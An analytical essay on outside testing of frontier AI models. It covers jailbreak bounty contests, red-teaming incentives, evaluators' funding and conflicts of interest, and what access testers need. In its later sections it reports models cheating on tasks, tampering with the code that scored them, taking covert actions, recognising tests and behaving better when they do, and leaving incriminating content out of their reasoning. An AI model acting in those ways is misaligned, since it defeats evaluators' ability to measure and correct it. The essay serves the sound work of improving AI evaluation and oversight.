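Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives unusually full results for two contests. Both tested classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers. In the first contest, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype, an average of about 16 hours each. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions in detail, but nobody found one.

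In February 2025 Anthropic opened an improved version, which refused fewer harmless requests, to the public for a week. It counted 339 people who passed at least one of the eight levels and estimated that they spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Four participants passed every level, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak, that another was borderline, and that the other two did not meet its definition. It had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 two days into the contest, and it eventually paid $55,000, including awards to the two of these four who had won neither prize.

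The second system did not hold, but it was a different system tested under different conditions. The questions concerned only chemical weapons, and participants got immediate automated grades, which Anthropic points out a real attacker would not have. The results do not show which change mattered. The first contest's "thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak" is therefore a result for one system under one set of rules, and provides little evidence about how the next system will perform.

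Anthropic's account is still a good model for other developers. It published the number of participants, the hours, its definition of success and its reasons for disputed decisions. It also disclosed that its automated grader had made mistakes and that it had regraded the submissions of two people who narrowly failed. Readers who disagree with the company's definition of "universal" can still see that four people completed the challenge.

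### What pay per flaw encourages

Bounties have a clear advantage over fees because a bounty hunter has no financial reason to soften a finding. The greater risk is that bounty hunters exaggerate, which the developer can counter by asking for proof. The developer has a reason to rate flaws as minor so that it pays smaller rewards, although a large company probably cares more about avoiding the embarrassment of admitting a serious flaw.

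Bounties also influence who keeps searching. Suppose a skilled tester values her time at $100 an hour and expects a serious attempt to take 100 hours. A $50,000 reward justifies the attempt only if she has at least a 20% chance of winning, and a $25,000 reward only if she has at least a 40% chance. When safeguards improve and the reward stays the same, the best testers may leave for other work. A bounty that nobody wins may reflect strong safeguards or a lack of capable people trying, and readers need to know how long testers spent and how skilled they were to tell which. In Anthropic's week-long contest, prizes averaged less than $15 per hour of participants' time, and almost all of the 339 participants received nothing.

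Rewarding only the first success makes the work a bigger gamble for testers. It encourages them to report a flaw before they have explored how far it extends, and to keep their methods secret from one another. Anthropic's public programme pays only the first person to report a flaw and makes one payment for several flaws with the same cause, so the number of payments can understate how many people found a problem.

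Private bounties give testers the hope of another invitation. Anthropic started its 2025 programme with testers from the previous one and moved them to the next when the 2025 programme ended. OpenAI invites people from what it calls a vetted list of trusted biology red teamers. Finding flaws presumably helps a tester stay on such a list, so hoping for more work is less likely to soften their findings than it is for a tester who earns a fee. But it may discourage them from disputing the company's verdict, particularly in public.

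The confidentiality agreement in OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5 covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications, which makes it difficult for a tester to dispute a decision publicly. There is good reason to keep a working attack secret if it could help someone seeking a biological weapon, but the agreement applies equally to findings the company pays for and those it rejects. As worded, it could leave a tester unpaid and barred from telling anyone that the company had rejected the claim.

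Public programmes are less strict. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to disclose flaws, but it asks them to wait for its written confirmation and sets no deadline for giving it. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty follows the rules of its older security programme, with some additions. According to BestHub's *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty*, those rules require secrecy until OpenAI authorises disclosure, typically within 90 days. Both developers therefore keep some control over when the public learns of a flaw. Recruited red teamers accept similar limits, so being paid per flaw does not make a tester freer to publish.

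### Disagreement over how serious a flaw is

An incident in June 2026 shows how much can depend on who rates a finding. Researchers at Amazon found a way past the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government learned of their report and on 12 June imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

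Anthropic considered the flaw minor. It found in testing that several less capable models could produce the same results, and that the technique did not unlock the dangerous abilities the safeguards were meant to block, but it strengthened the safeguards anyway. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the US testing centre, judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic may well have been right about the danger, but a bounty that pays only for universal jailbreaks would have paid nothing for this finding, which took two models off the market.

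Anthropic responded by drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. As Anthropic explains it, assessors score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, but a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is automatically level 0. Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it, which limits a developer's freedom to play down a flaw.

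Testers can cite a published scale when they dispute a rating, but assigning the scores behind it still requires judgement, and the scores depend on timing. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model that found a famous software flaw would have received a serious rating in 2021 but would rate 0 today, because ordinary scanners now detect the flaw. A technique also scores lower for discoverability if a trusted tester keeps it secret. This is reasonable as a measure of immediate danger, but keeping a finding secret can make it look less serious.

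### A harm that nobody asked about

Suppose a tester discovers that a chatbot will readily help plan a telephone scam against elderly people, with no malware or hacking involved. Anthropic lists such fraud as outside the scope of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, though it says separate classifiers block some of the activities on that list. A report would fit poorly in the company's programme for cyber jailbreaks, and its public bounty excludes harmful output. The tester could email Anthropic, but with no promise of payment. OpenAI might pay under its case-by-case rule, but only if its staff agreed that the flaw had a discrete fix. There may be no such fix, because the same ability lets a model write persuasive sales calls and persuasive scams. Bounty hunters who read these rules therefore have little reason to look for the problem.

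A red teamer with open-ended instructions would earn the same fee for hours spent on the scam as for any others, and could include it in the report. Red teamers discovered GPT-4o's voice imitation through this kind of broad human testing. A bounty might well have missed it, because an occasional fault is hard to reproduce on demand. Paying for time therefore seems better for finding harms the developer did not anticipate, while a bounty is better for keeping many people attacking an existing safeguard.

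The advantage disappears if the instructions are narrow. Someone hired to test a model's knowledge of biology, with a set form for reporting results, may have nowhere to record a scam. Pursuing it would take hours that the company is paying for them to spend on biology, and a tester who hopes for another invitation might mention it once and move on. The company could then decide that the behaviour breaks no existing policy, and the confidentiality agreement would stop the tester from taking it further.

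A bounty hunter who finds a flaw outside the programme might be freer to publish it, because the disclosure rules may not apply. But Anthropic's promise not to take legal action covers only research that follows its bounty policy, so the bounty hunter could also lose that protection.

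## Who funds evaluation organisations and how conflicts are disclosed

An evaluation organisation, unlike an individual red teamer with a job elsewhere, has to pay its staff all year, even when no developer has a model ready to test. Its regular funding sources therefore matter as much to its independence as the fee for any one job.

### Who performs and funds the tests in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), matches all 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organisations that performed them and to those organisations' funders. Developers performed 68% of the evaluations internally, which leaves about 166 external evaluations, or slightly more than two per card.

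The same outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and some receive money from a developer whose models they help evaluate. The evaluators' funding comes from a few philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is significantly more concentrated than chance would produce.

Concentrated funding makes evaluators vulnerable to one funder's decisions, though it does not show that anyone wants lenient findings. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay on the finances of AI safety groups, gives the example of Redwood Research, a laboratory that tests safety methods. Redwood reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, a year in which it spent $2.9 million. The drop may have had an ordinary cause, such as the end of a grant cycle, but an organisation with such finances has good reason to keep its main funder happy.

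The ICML figures count each evaluation equally, so a quick benchmark run can weigh as much as a review lasting several weeks. They also include only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose, so they probably understate how often developers pay for outside tests of their own models.

### Fees and free computing

OpenAI offers to pay all outside assessors, arguing that the field needs stable funding. The case of the underpaid auditors in Gujarat somewhat supports that argument, but an assessor whose fee does not depend on the result still hopes to be hired again.

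METR relies on donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026, allows it to sell evaluations to developers. Transluce must disclose that the evaluation was paid for, and must require the developer to disclose this too when using the result to satisfy a regulator or reassure the public. Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations at the time of the update.

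These policies partly settle who is paid in the pilots that OpenAI announced in November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors that will work inside the company: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither the organisation nor its staff will accept payment, though OpenAI will cover computing, devices and workspace. METR will also take no fee if it keeps to its usual practice. Apollo Research and Goodfire may accept payment, since both have products of their own and OpenAI's general offer of compensation covers every assessor.

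Free model use is harder to classify than a fee. METR receives "significant free tokens" from developers, who charge for their models by the token, a unit of text. An evaluator that uses free tokens to test the donor's own model gains little, because it could not do the job without running the model. But METR also uses them for research and engineering. If an organisation would otherwise have spent $500,000 a year on model use for its general work, free tokens help its budget as much as a $500,000 donation. Readers could judge the size of this support better from the amounts than from the word "significant". Transluce promises to mention such credits in each publication that relied on them.

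### Donations from people with stakes in AI companies

In 2025, Transluce received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. It received nothing directly from the companies. The donations were unrestricted, so the donors could not choose what Transluce studied, and its policy forbids funding that gives a donor editorial control. Still, Transluce could lose donations worth 38% of its 2025 revenue if it lost the goodwill of these employees.

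Funding could bias an evaluator against a developer as well as towards it. When Transluce assesses OpenAI, for example, its larger financial tie is to employees of OpenAI's competitor. Transluce's policy requires it to disclose, alongside its findings, any funding from the developer, immediate competitors, or the employees of either.

METR has a stricter rule and refuses donations made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction. Both policies are based on employment, but a person can profit from an AI company without working for it. Transluce counts donors as employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave the money, so someone who resigned, kept a large shareholding and donated the next day would not appear in the 38%.

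The published rule against employees' money would not exclude support linked to investors either. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, is an observer on its board, and backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund. METR lists that fund's recommendations among its sources of support.

| Source of support | METR | Transluce |
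|---|---|---|
| Fees from developers | Has not accepted any | Permitted with disclosure; no paid evaluations by November 2026 |
| Donations from developers' current employees | Refuses them | Accepts them and publishes their share of revenue |
| Donations from investors or former employees | Outside the stated ban | Outside the published share |
| Free computing or credits | Accepts them | May accept them, with disclosure |

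Tallinn is also the main funder of SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies on their safety practices. An Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board and has commented on the rating method. SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first, which appears biased, but it has also downgraded the company three times, to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. Neither fact settles whether the funding affects the ratings, and readers have little other evidence because, according to the essay, SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy.

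The largest philanthropic funder in the field is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which distributes money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that it supplies 30 to 40% of all tracked funding for AI safety research. That estimate warrants some caution, because the essay describes the same $336 million as AI safety spending since 2017 in one place and as spending on all causes since 2011 in another. Coefficient Giving's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that these ties have influenced any grant.

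Such ties may soon involve far more money. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth but have not named recipients. METR's rule would stop it from accepting a gift from a founder who still worked at Anthropic. It is less clear whether the rule would apply if a founder gave to a charitable fund whose own staff then chose METR.

### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, has published a standard for independent evaluations called AEF-1. METR (2025) reports that its staff contributed to the text, so evaluators helped write the rules by which readers are to judge them.

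Section 2.2 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.3 requires evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it, and Transluce designed its policy to meet this condition. Section 2.4 requires them to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. Evaluators must disclose equity ties, including any stake in the evaluator held by one of the developer's competitors (2.4(3)), and whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors (2.4(5)).

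Section 2.2 prohibits an arrangement, while section 2.4 only requires disclosing it to readers. An evaluator with several conflicts can therefore comply with section 2.4 by reporting them.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, a September 2026 open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies, opposes any payment or reward that depends on the findings. The letter, which more than 100 people signed, also opposes AI companies owning or governing the evaluator, or having other significant business with it. These terms would allow a flat fee for an evaluation but not a large software contract between the same two organisations.

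### Job talks during an assessment

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks these rules are much too weak. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he argued that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that support the evaluators, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. People involved in the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1, and he then examined its wording in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026).

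His most convincing objection is to the word "simultaneously", which limits AEF-1's employment question to the present. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer "No". By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

Bak-Coleman found examples in published work. One researcher left OpenAI for METR and later contributed to a METR report that evaluated OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist does not show the earlier job. Another had advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to the GPT-4o system card, then co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated the same model. Both describe this work on their own websites, so nobody was hiding it, but readers should not have to research each contributor's career.

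In a third example, from November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR accurately answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment in AEF-1's checklist and disclosed the talks elsewhere in the report. Bak-Coleman cites that disclosure as his source. The case is strong evidence that the checklist has a gap, but the disclosure makes it poor evidence that METR conceals its conflicts.

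METR's policy is broader than the checklist. As Bak-Coleman quotes it, staff should write down the full details of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Job talks with the assessed company would worry many reasonable outsiders. The test's weakness is that METR applies it to itself, and auditing experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest that people underestimate how much a role affects their judgement. METR also limits what it discloses, through a confidentiality policy that assigns information about its funding and relations with developers to six levels, from public to tightly restricted (METR, 2026).

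Readers learn from the disclosure that the evaluator had a reason to please Anthropic, but not whether this affected the evaluation. They cannot easily work that out, because Anthropic had evidence removed from the report and, according to METR, much of it was open to several plausible interpretations. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, METR disagreed with Anthropic on one important point, which is some reassurance, though not proof.

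A better remedy would be to limit what the person does. Bak-Coleman cites two American heart associations whose guideline panels let members with relevant commercial ties join a discussion but not vote on the recommendations affected. An evaluator who is discussing a job with a developer could likewise explain technical evidence to colleagues and leave the conclusions to them. Transluce partly does this by removing anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in it, from evaluations of that developer's systems. Its policy does not mention job offers, but staff must report potential conflicts and managers can then restrict their work. OpenAI's rules for its pilots include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", presumably a required wait before people move between an assessor and the company.

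Curi reported that AI companies and safety officials usually respond to complaints about staff movement by saying that the research community has always been small and that people from the leading laboratories are well suited to evaluating models. They are probably right that a four-year ban on former employees would deprive evaluators of some of their best staff. That objection does not apply to listing previous jobs in a report, which would take almost no effort.

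Family ties raise similar problems. Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister before assessing it, and says no specific question in AEF-1's checklist would detect this. Transluce's rule on financial interests also covers spouses, partners and dependants but not siblings. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of a security incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face was married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano had joined after the investigation ended. This answers whether the roles overlapped, but, as with job talks, a reader might also want to know when discussions about the board seat began.

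### Goodfire and a competitor's investment

Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its four assessors. Bak-Coleman uses this case to illustrate another gap in AEF-1, whose Section 2.2 forbids control by the developer under assessment but not by its competitors. If Anthropic still holds its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under 2.4(3), but 2.2 would not prevent the assessment.

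He adds that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A small shareholding may bring no influence. If it did, OpenAI would be most at risk, both from an unfair assessment and from a rival's portfolio company seeing its internal work. OpenAI signed the agreement anyway, which suggests it was not very worried.

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter is stricter than AEF-1 on this point. It says that AI companies in general should not own or govern embedded evaluators, which appears to include competitors, but it does not specify whether a minority stake counts as ownership. A numerical threshold would help. It would also help if Goodfire disclosed the size of Anthropic's stake and whether it includes a board seat or voting rights.

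Goodfire's relationship with OpenAI itself may matter more. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that Goodfire will use its own platform to help monitor and debug training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, and will publish what it learns. Mowshowitz comments that this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but Goodfire also knows from the offer how much a good relationship with OpenAI could be worth.

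Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, and a developer should be free to hire specialists for that purpose. But describing all four organisations as independent assessors may lead readers to give a supplier's findings the same weight as those of an evaluator with nothing to sell. Apollo Research could face a milder version of this problem. It has long done joint research with OpenAI, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) appears on a website that also invites visitors to try Apollo's product, Watcher. If OpenAI became a major customer for Watcher, this would probably breach the Forum's condition about other significant business.

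### Ties to effective altruism

Some critics object more to evaluators' shared outlook than to particular payments. Many evaluators have worked for, or received money from, funders associated with effective altruism. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Page Hedley, who leads the evaluation organisation Guidelight. Hedley has advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, held a fellowship at CSET, run the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute. Bak-Coleman counts Longview as an effective altruist charity and says the movement has also funded CSET and the Forecasting Research Institute.

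Critics disagree about which way this outlook would bias evaluators. Some suspect evaluators of being alarmist, but Curi found that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing groups too close to the leading companies. Both criticisms could be true of different people, since someone who fears an AI catastrophe may trust a developer too much if its founders share that fear.

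Disclosure can show where an evaluator's money comes from. METR's list of supporters, for example, includes Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Disclosure works much less well for beliefs, which, unlike jobs and donations, have no start dates or amounts to report. A form asking evaluators about their philosophical views would be intrusive and easy to evade, and few readers would know how to use the answers.

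A shared outlook probably has its greatest effect on which questions evaluators ask. People who took up this work because they fear losing control of AI will test for that, and may never test for fraud against elderly people. This omission could go unnoticed even if every result they publish is correct and their conflict-of-interest forms are complete.

Variety among evaluators would address this better than disclosure would. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to admit several organisations with different viewpoints and expertise, and to let them publish their disagreements. This will help only if the organisations think differently, and the concentration reported in the ICML paper gives some reason to doubt that they do. The founder of Coordinal Research, a safety group, described the field as having "effectively one big funder". Coefficient Giving had just declined his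 bid for $1 million, so he was not a neutral source, but his description fits the mapping.

Bak-Coleman asks how the public would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups that assessed those companies. The comparison works well for donors who hold shares in AI companies. He objects that AEF-1 allows such holdings to go undisclosed, and the employee-based rules at METR and Transluce only partly fill this gap. The comparison works less well for donors with no such stake who give because they are worried about AI, since they may have strong opinions about the result but do not profit from a favourable one.

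### Dependence on access without a fee

Evaluators who refuse all fees can still hope to be invited back, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with this. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* makes the same point about METR, saying that METR's financial independence shifted the problem without solving it.

Transluce's pilot shows how this can arise even without payment. OpenAI approves the individual staff members who take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to carry out a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027 but have not finalised the details, so Transluce may have to write its report on the first project while still negotiating the second. Transluce has disclosed this plan and will publish which requests OpenAI approved or declined. An evaluator could answer the employment and equity questions in AEF-1's checklist without disclosing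 such negotiations.

Refusing fees still makes it easier for an evaluator to be honest. Suppose two evaluators each publish a harsh report and the developer drops them both. One had earned 40% of its income from that developer and now has to dismiss staff. The other lives on donations, so it loses access to the developer's unreleased models but can still pay its staff and explain publicly what happened. Its income may suffer later, though, if donors supported it partly because it had that access.

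Evaluators also depend less on any one developer when they work with several. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so no single company can end its work by shutting it out. Established evaluators also have some bargaining power because there are few of them, and a developer that publicly drops one has few credible replacements. Neither protection would help much if all the developers came to prefer less demanding assessors. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* notes that METR has acknowledged that companies have no legal obligation to give outside organisations the access they need for safety testing.

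## What testers need to see and for how long

An evaluator can publish a misleading result if the developer limits what the evaluator can examine, even if it takes no money from the developer and writes the whole report itself. A company that lets outsiders test only the finished chatbot may get accurate reports that don't show what the model could do if its safeguards failed. Even if the company restricts access only to protect its trade secrets, it still determines which dangers the testers can find.

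Sometimes the developer grants no early access. Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). More often, outsiders get partial access, and readers have to judge how much testers could conclude from it.

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access into three parts: what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They argue that more access reduces both missed dangers and false alarms. They base this on published research and discussions with experts, not on a trial that gave similar testers different access, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

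### What each kind of access allows

With black-box access, a tester sees only what goes into a model and what comes out. White-box access adds full use of the model's internals, and grey-box access falls between the two. Charnock and colleagues count access to a model's unfiltered versions, written reasoning and earlier checkpoints as black-box access. Two evaluators who both report "black-box access" may therefore have had very different chances of finding a problem.

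| What the tester can use | What the tester can learn | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Whether an attack works on what customers use | Whether a refusal hides a dangerous ability |
| Version without safety filters | What the model can do if its safeguards fail | How well the safeguards work |
| Written reasoning | Whether the model refused, cheated or suspected a test | Anything the model did not write down |
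| Earlier checkpoints | When a behaviour appeared during training | Whether the final version still has it |
| Fine-tuning | Whether further training brings out hidden abilities | How easily ordinary users could reach them |
| Internals | Whether activity inside the model fits its answers | What that activity means |
| Training records | Whether the model saw dangerous material or test answers | How much it learned from them |
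| Company documents | Whether internal results support public claims | Whether the documents are complete |

Black-box testing can miss harmful answers that a model gives only rarely. If a model gives a harmful answer to a certain question once in every 1,000 attempts, a tester who asks 300 times has only a 26% chance of seeing it, and would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance. The public product may limit how many questions a user can ask, which makes this harder. Grey-box access can include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to choose each possible next word. In the simplest case, where one word separates a harmful answer from a safe one, a tester could see the 0.1% chance with a single query.

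Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples the tester chooses. A model that has learned to refuse may still have dangerous knowledge, which fine-tuning can bring out. This matters most when customers can fine-tune the model too. White-box access also includes gradients, which show how small changes would affect the model's answer, so testers can search for attacks systematically. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from models whose internals anyone can download. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried full white-box access on a closed model.

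More information can also make a model look less dangerous. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had cheated in some of its successful attempts, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI's May 2026 guidance for evaluators. A tester who had seen only the scores would probably have published the higher figure.

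Company documents help testers interpret their own results, but the form of the information matters. OpenAI has assured METR that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That is useful, but METR had to take the company's word for it. With the full internal results, an evaluator could look for contradictions itself and might notice a test that the company had run badly.

### Time as a form of access

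Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show how they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but testers have often had much less. Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025. They found no leading developer that had allowed more than 20 business days.

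In a week, testers can run existing benchmarks and try familiar attacks. They rarely have time to design a test for a new ability or rerun a test that failed for technical reasons. Testing on a short deadline therefore tends to cover dangers people already know how to measure.

Testers had days to examine OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved said the work had become less thorough. The comparison is rough, since the six months may have included testing by OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI states in the o3 system card that METR's work spanned 15 days and covered earlier checkpoints.

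METR still found that o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of attempts, and that in 5 of 24 runs of one programming task it successfully tampered with the code that scored it. METR saw no sign of sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), but warned that the model's outputs would not necessarily reveal it. Another month of reading the same outputs might therefore not have settled whether o3 was sandbagging.

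A few months later, METR was among the organisations that could read GPT-5's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that an automated review of this reasoning helped show that the model was unlikely to be sandbagging. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which increased METR's confidence in its results. METR's methods had changed too, so the extra access does not explain the whole difference, but it gave METR evidence on a question it could not resolve for o3.

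Computing resources limit testers much as time does. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget for a set of simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. An evaluator limited to the smaller budget would have underestimated the model.

To interpret a reassuring result, readers need to know what the testers could see and how long they had. When Anthropic summarised its assessment of Claude Fable 5.1 in 2026, it wrote that METR's testing "produced findings consistent with this assessment". Readers can't tell from that sentence alone whether METR worked for three days or three months.

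Longer testing can delay a release, and the model may change so much in the meantime that outsiders assess a different version from the one released. A developer could reduce both problems by giving testers an early checkpoint for the longer tests, then a few days to repeat the most important ones on the final version. Testers also need access after release. If the developer updates or withdraws the model, nobody can repeat the original tests, so Charnock and colleagues recommend keeping the same version available to outside researchers.

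### Models that suspect a test

Reading a model's reasoning helps testers only if the reasoning includes the information they need. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing research institute AVERI, argues that black-box tests are also becoming unreliable because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and some behave better when they do. A deceptive model with this ability could pass every test and then act differently in use.

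The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Apollo Research and OpenAI edited o3's reasoning and measured how often the model then took covert actions. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated about being in a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in another set of cases, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who could not edit the reasoning would have seen only the 13.2% rate in the first set and could not have measured how much the model's suspicion had reduced it. The rate in ordinary use could differ from all four figures.

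A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of unspoken suspicion in 6.5% of cases, while the model voiced suspicion in only 0.8%. In a separate analysis using another technique, Anthropic found unspoken signs 16% of the time. These methods are new, and activity associated with tests does not prove that the model has concluded it is being tested. The measurements now come largely from developers, and outsiders with access to the internals could help establish how far to trust them.

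Apollo Research goes further and says evaluators must assume that this awareness is always present and always affects black-box results. That seems too strong as a factual claim, though it may be a sensible precaution. In one test, Apollo Research indicated to GPT-5.5 that high scores might block its release or lead the company to remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, but its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of samples. It may have had no inclination to underperform, or it may have behaved well because it recognised the test. Access to the reasoning let readers see that the good result was less conclusive than the answers alone suggested.

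Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to get raw reasoning, fine-tuning access, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and intermediate activations, which are the internal states a model produces while working out an answer. It argues that a company that can suppress a model's awareness of tests should let outsiders do the same, and that outsiders should get whatever access the company's own testers used unless the company can show they don't need it. Apollo Research specialises in evaluating deception and would benefit from these rules, but its argument rests on experiments that readers can assess separately from that interest.

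An advantage of the equal-access rule is that a developer could not easily dismiss a method as impractical after using it. But the rule would give outsiders no additional access if the company's own staff had never examined the model's internals. A developer that did little internal testing would owe outsiders little access, so the rule also needs a minimum standard.

### The case for limits

Developers have good reasons to restrict access. Someone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, could run it without the developer's safeguards. A malicious tester could use an unfiltered version to plan a cyberattack. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. An evaluator that works with several companies might accidentally carry one company's methods to another. Staff also need time to prepare secure systems and supervise visitors.

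Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, examined which kinds of access create which risks. They wrote the report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google. Through three workshops and individual consultations, they heard from 39 people, including evaluators, security specialists and staff of leading AI companies. The table shows part of their matrix, which covers eight kinds of access and eight kinds of risk.

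| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting past safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and reading answers | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | Medium | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | Not applicable | Low | Medium | High |

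A "high" rating means an attack would be much harder without that kind of access. Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change a model's internals carries the most risk overall, while questioning the model and seeing evaluation results carry the least. They call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some threats are hypothetical.

The matrix supports careful handling more than refusing access. Its category for reading internals covers weights and activations, but the high rating for theft refers to copying the weights. Apollo Research asks for activations, which a developer can provide through an interface while keeping the weights on its own servers. Changing internals is most dangerous if the changes reach the version customers use. A tester who fine-tunes an isolated copy creates much less of that risk, although the copy could still be dangerous if it leaked.

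Most of the incidents that Hurel and colleagues cite did not involve evaluators. In one that came close, Meta released its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on a public file-sharing network. This is a strong argument against sending outsiders a copy of the weights, but a much weaker one against letting them work on the developer's systems.

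The report recommends accounts that expire automatically, hardware security keys, secure environments from which testers cannot export data, and security checks on evaluators. Charnock and colleagues likewise think developers can manage most of the risks, and that grey-box access with substantial information is already "clearly within reach". Some privacy tools still work poorly on very large models, so testers who need full white-box access may have to work on company premises for now.

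Security measures can affect testers' independence. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging and reviewing testers' sessions, and they make the developer responsible for reviewing patterns in testers' questions. Such reviews could expose an attempt to copy the model, but they would also let the developer see what testers suspect before they have finished investigating. An independent security team could review the logs instead and alert the developer only to signs of misuse. The recommendation that testers request only the access their stated task requires could also constrain them, because a tester who follows an unexpected clue may need access that nobody planned for.

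### Who sets the questions

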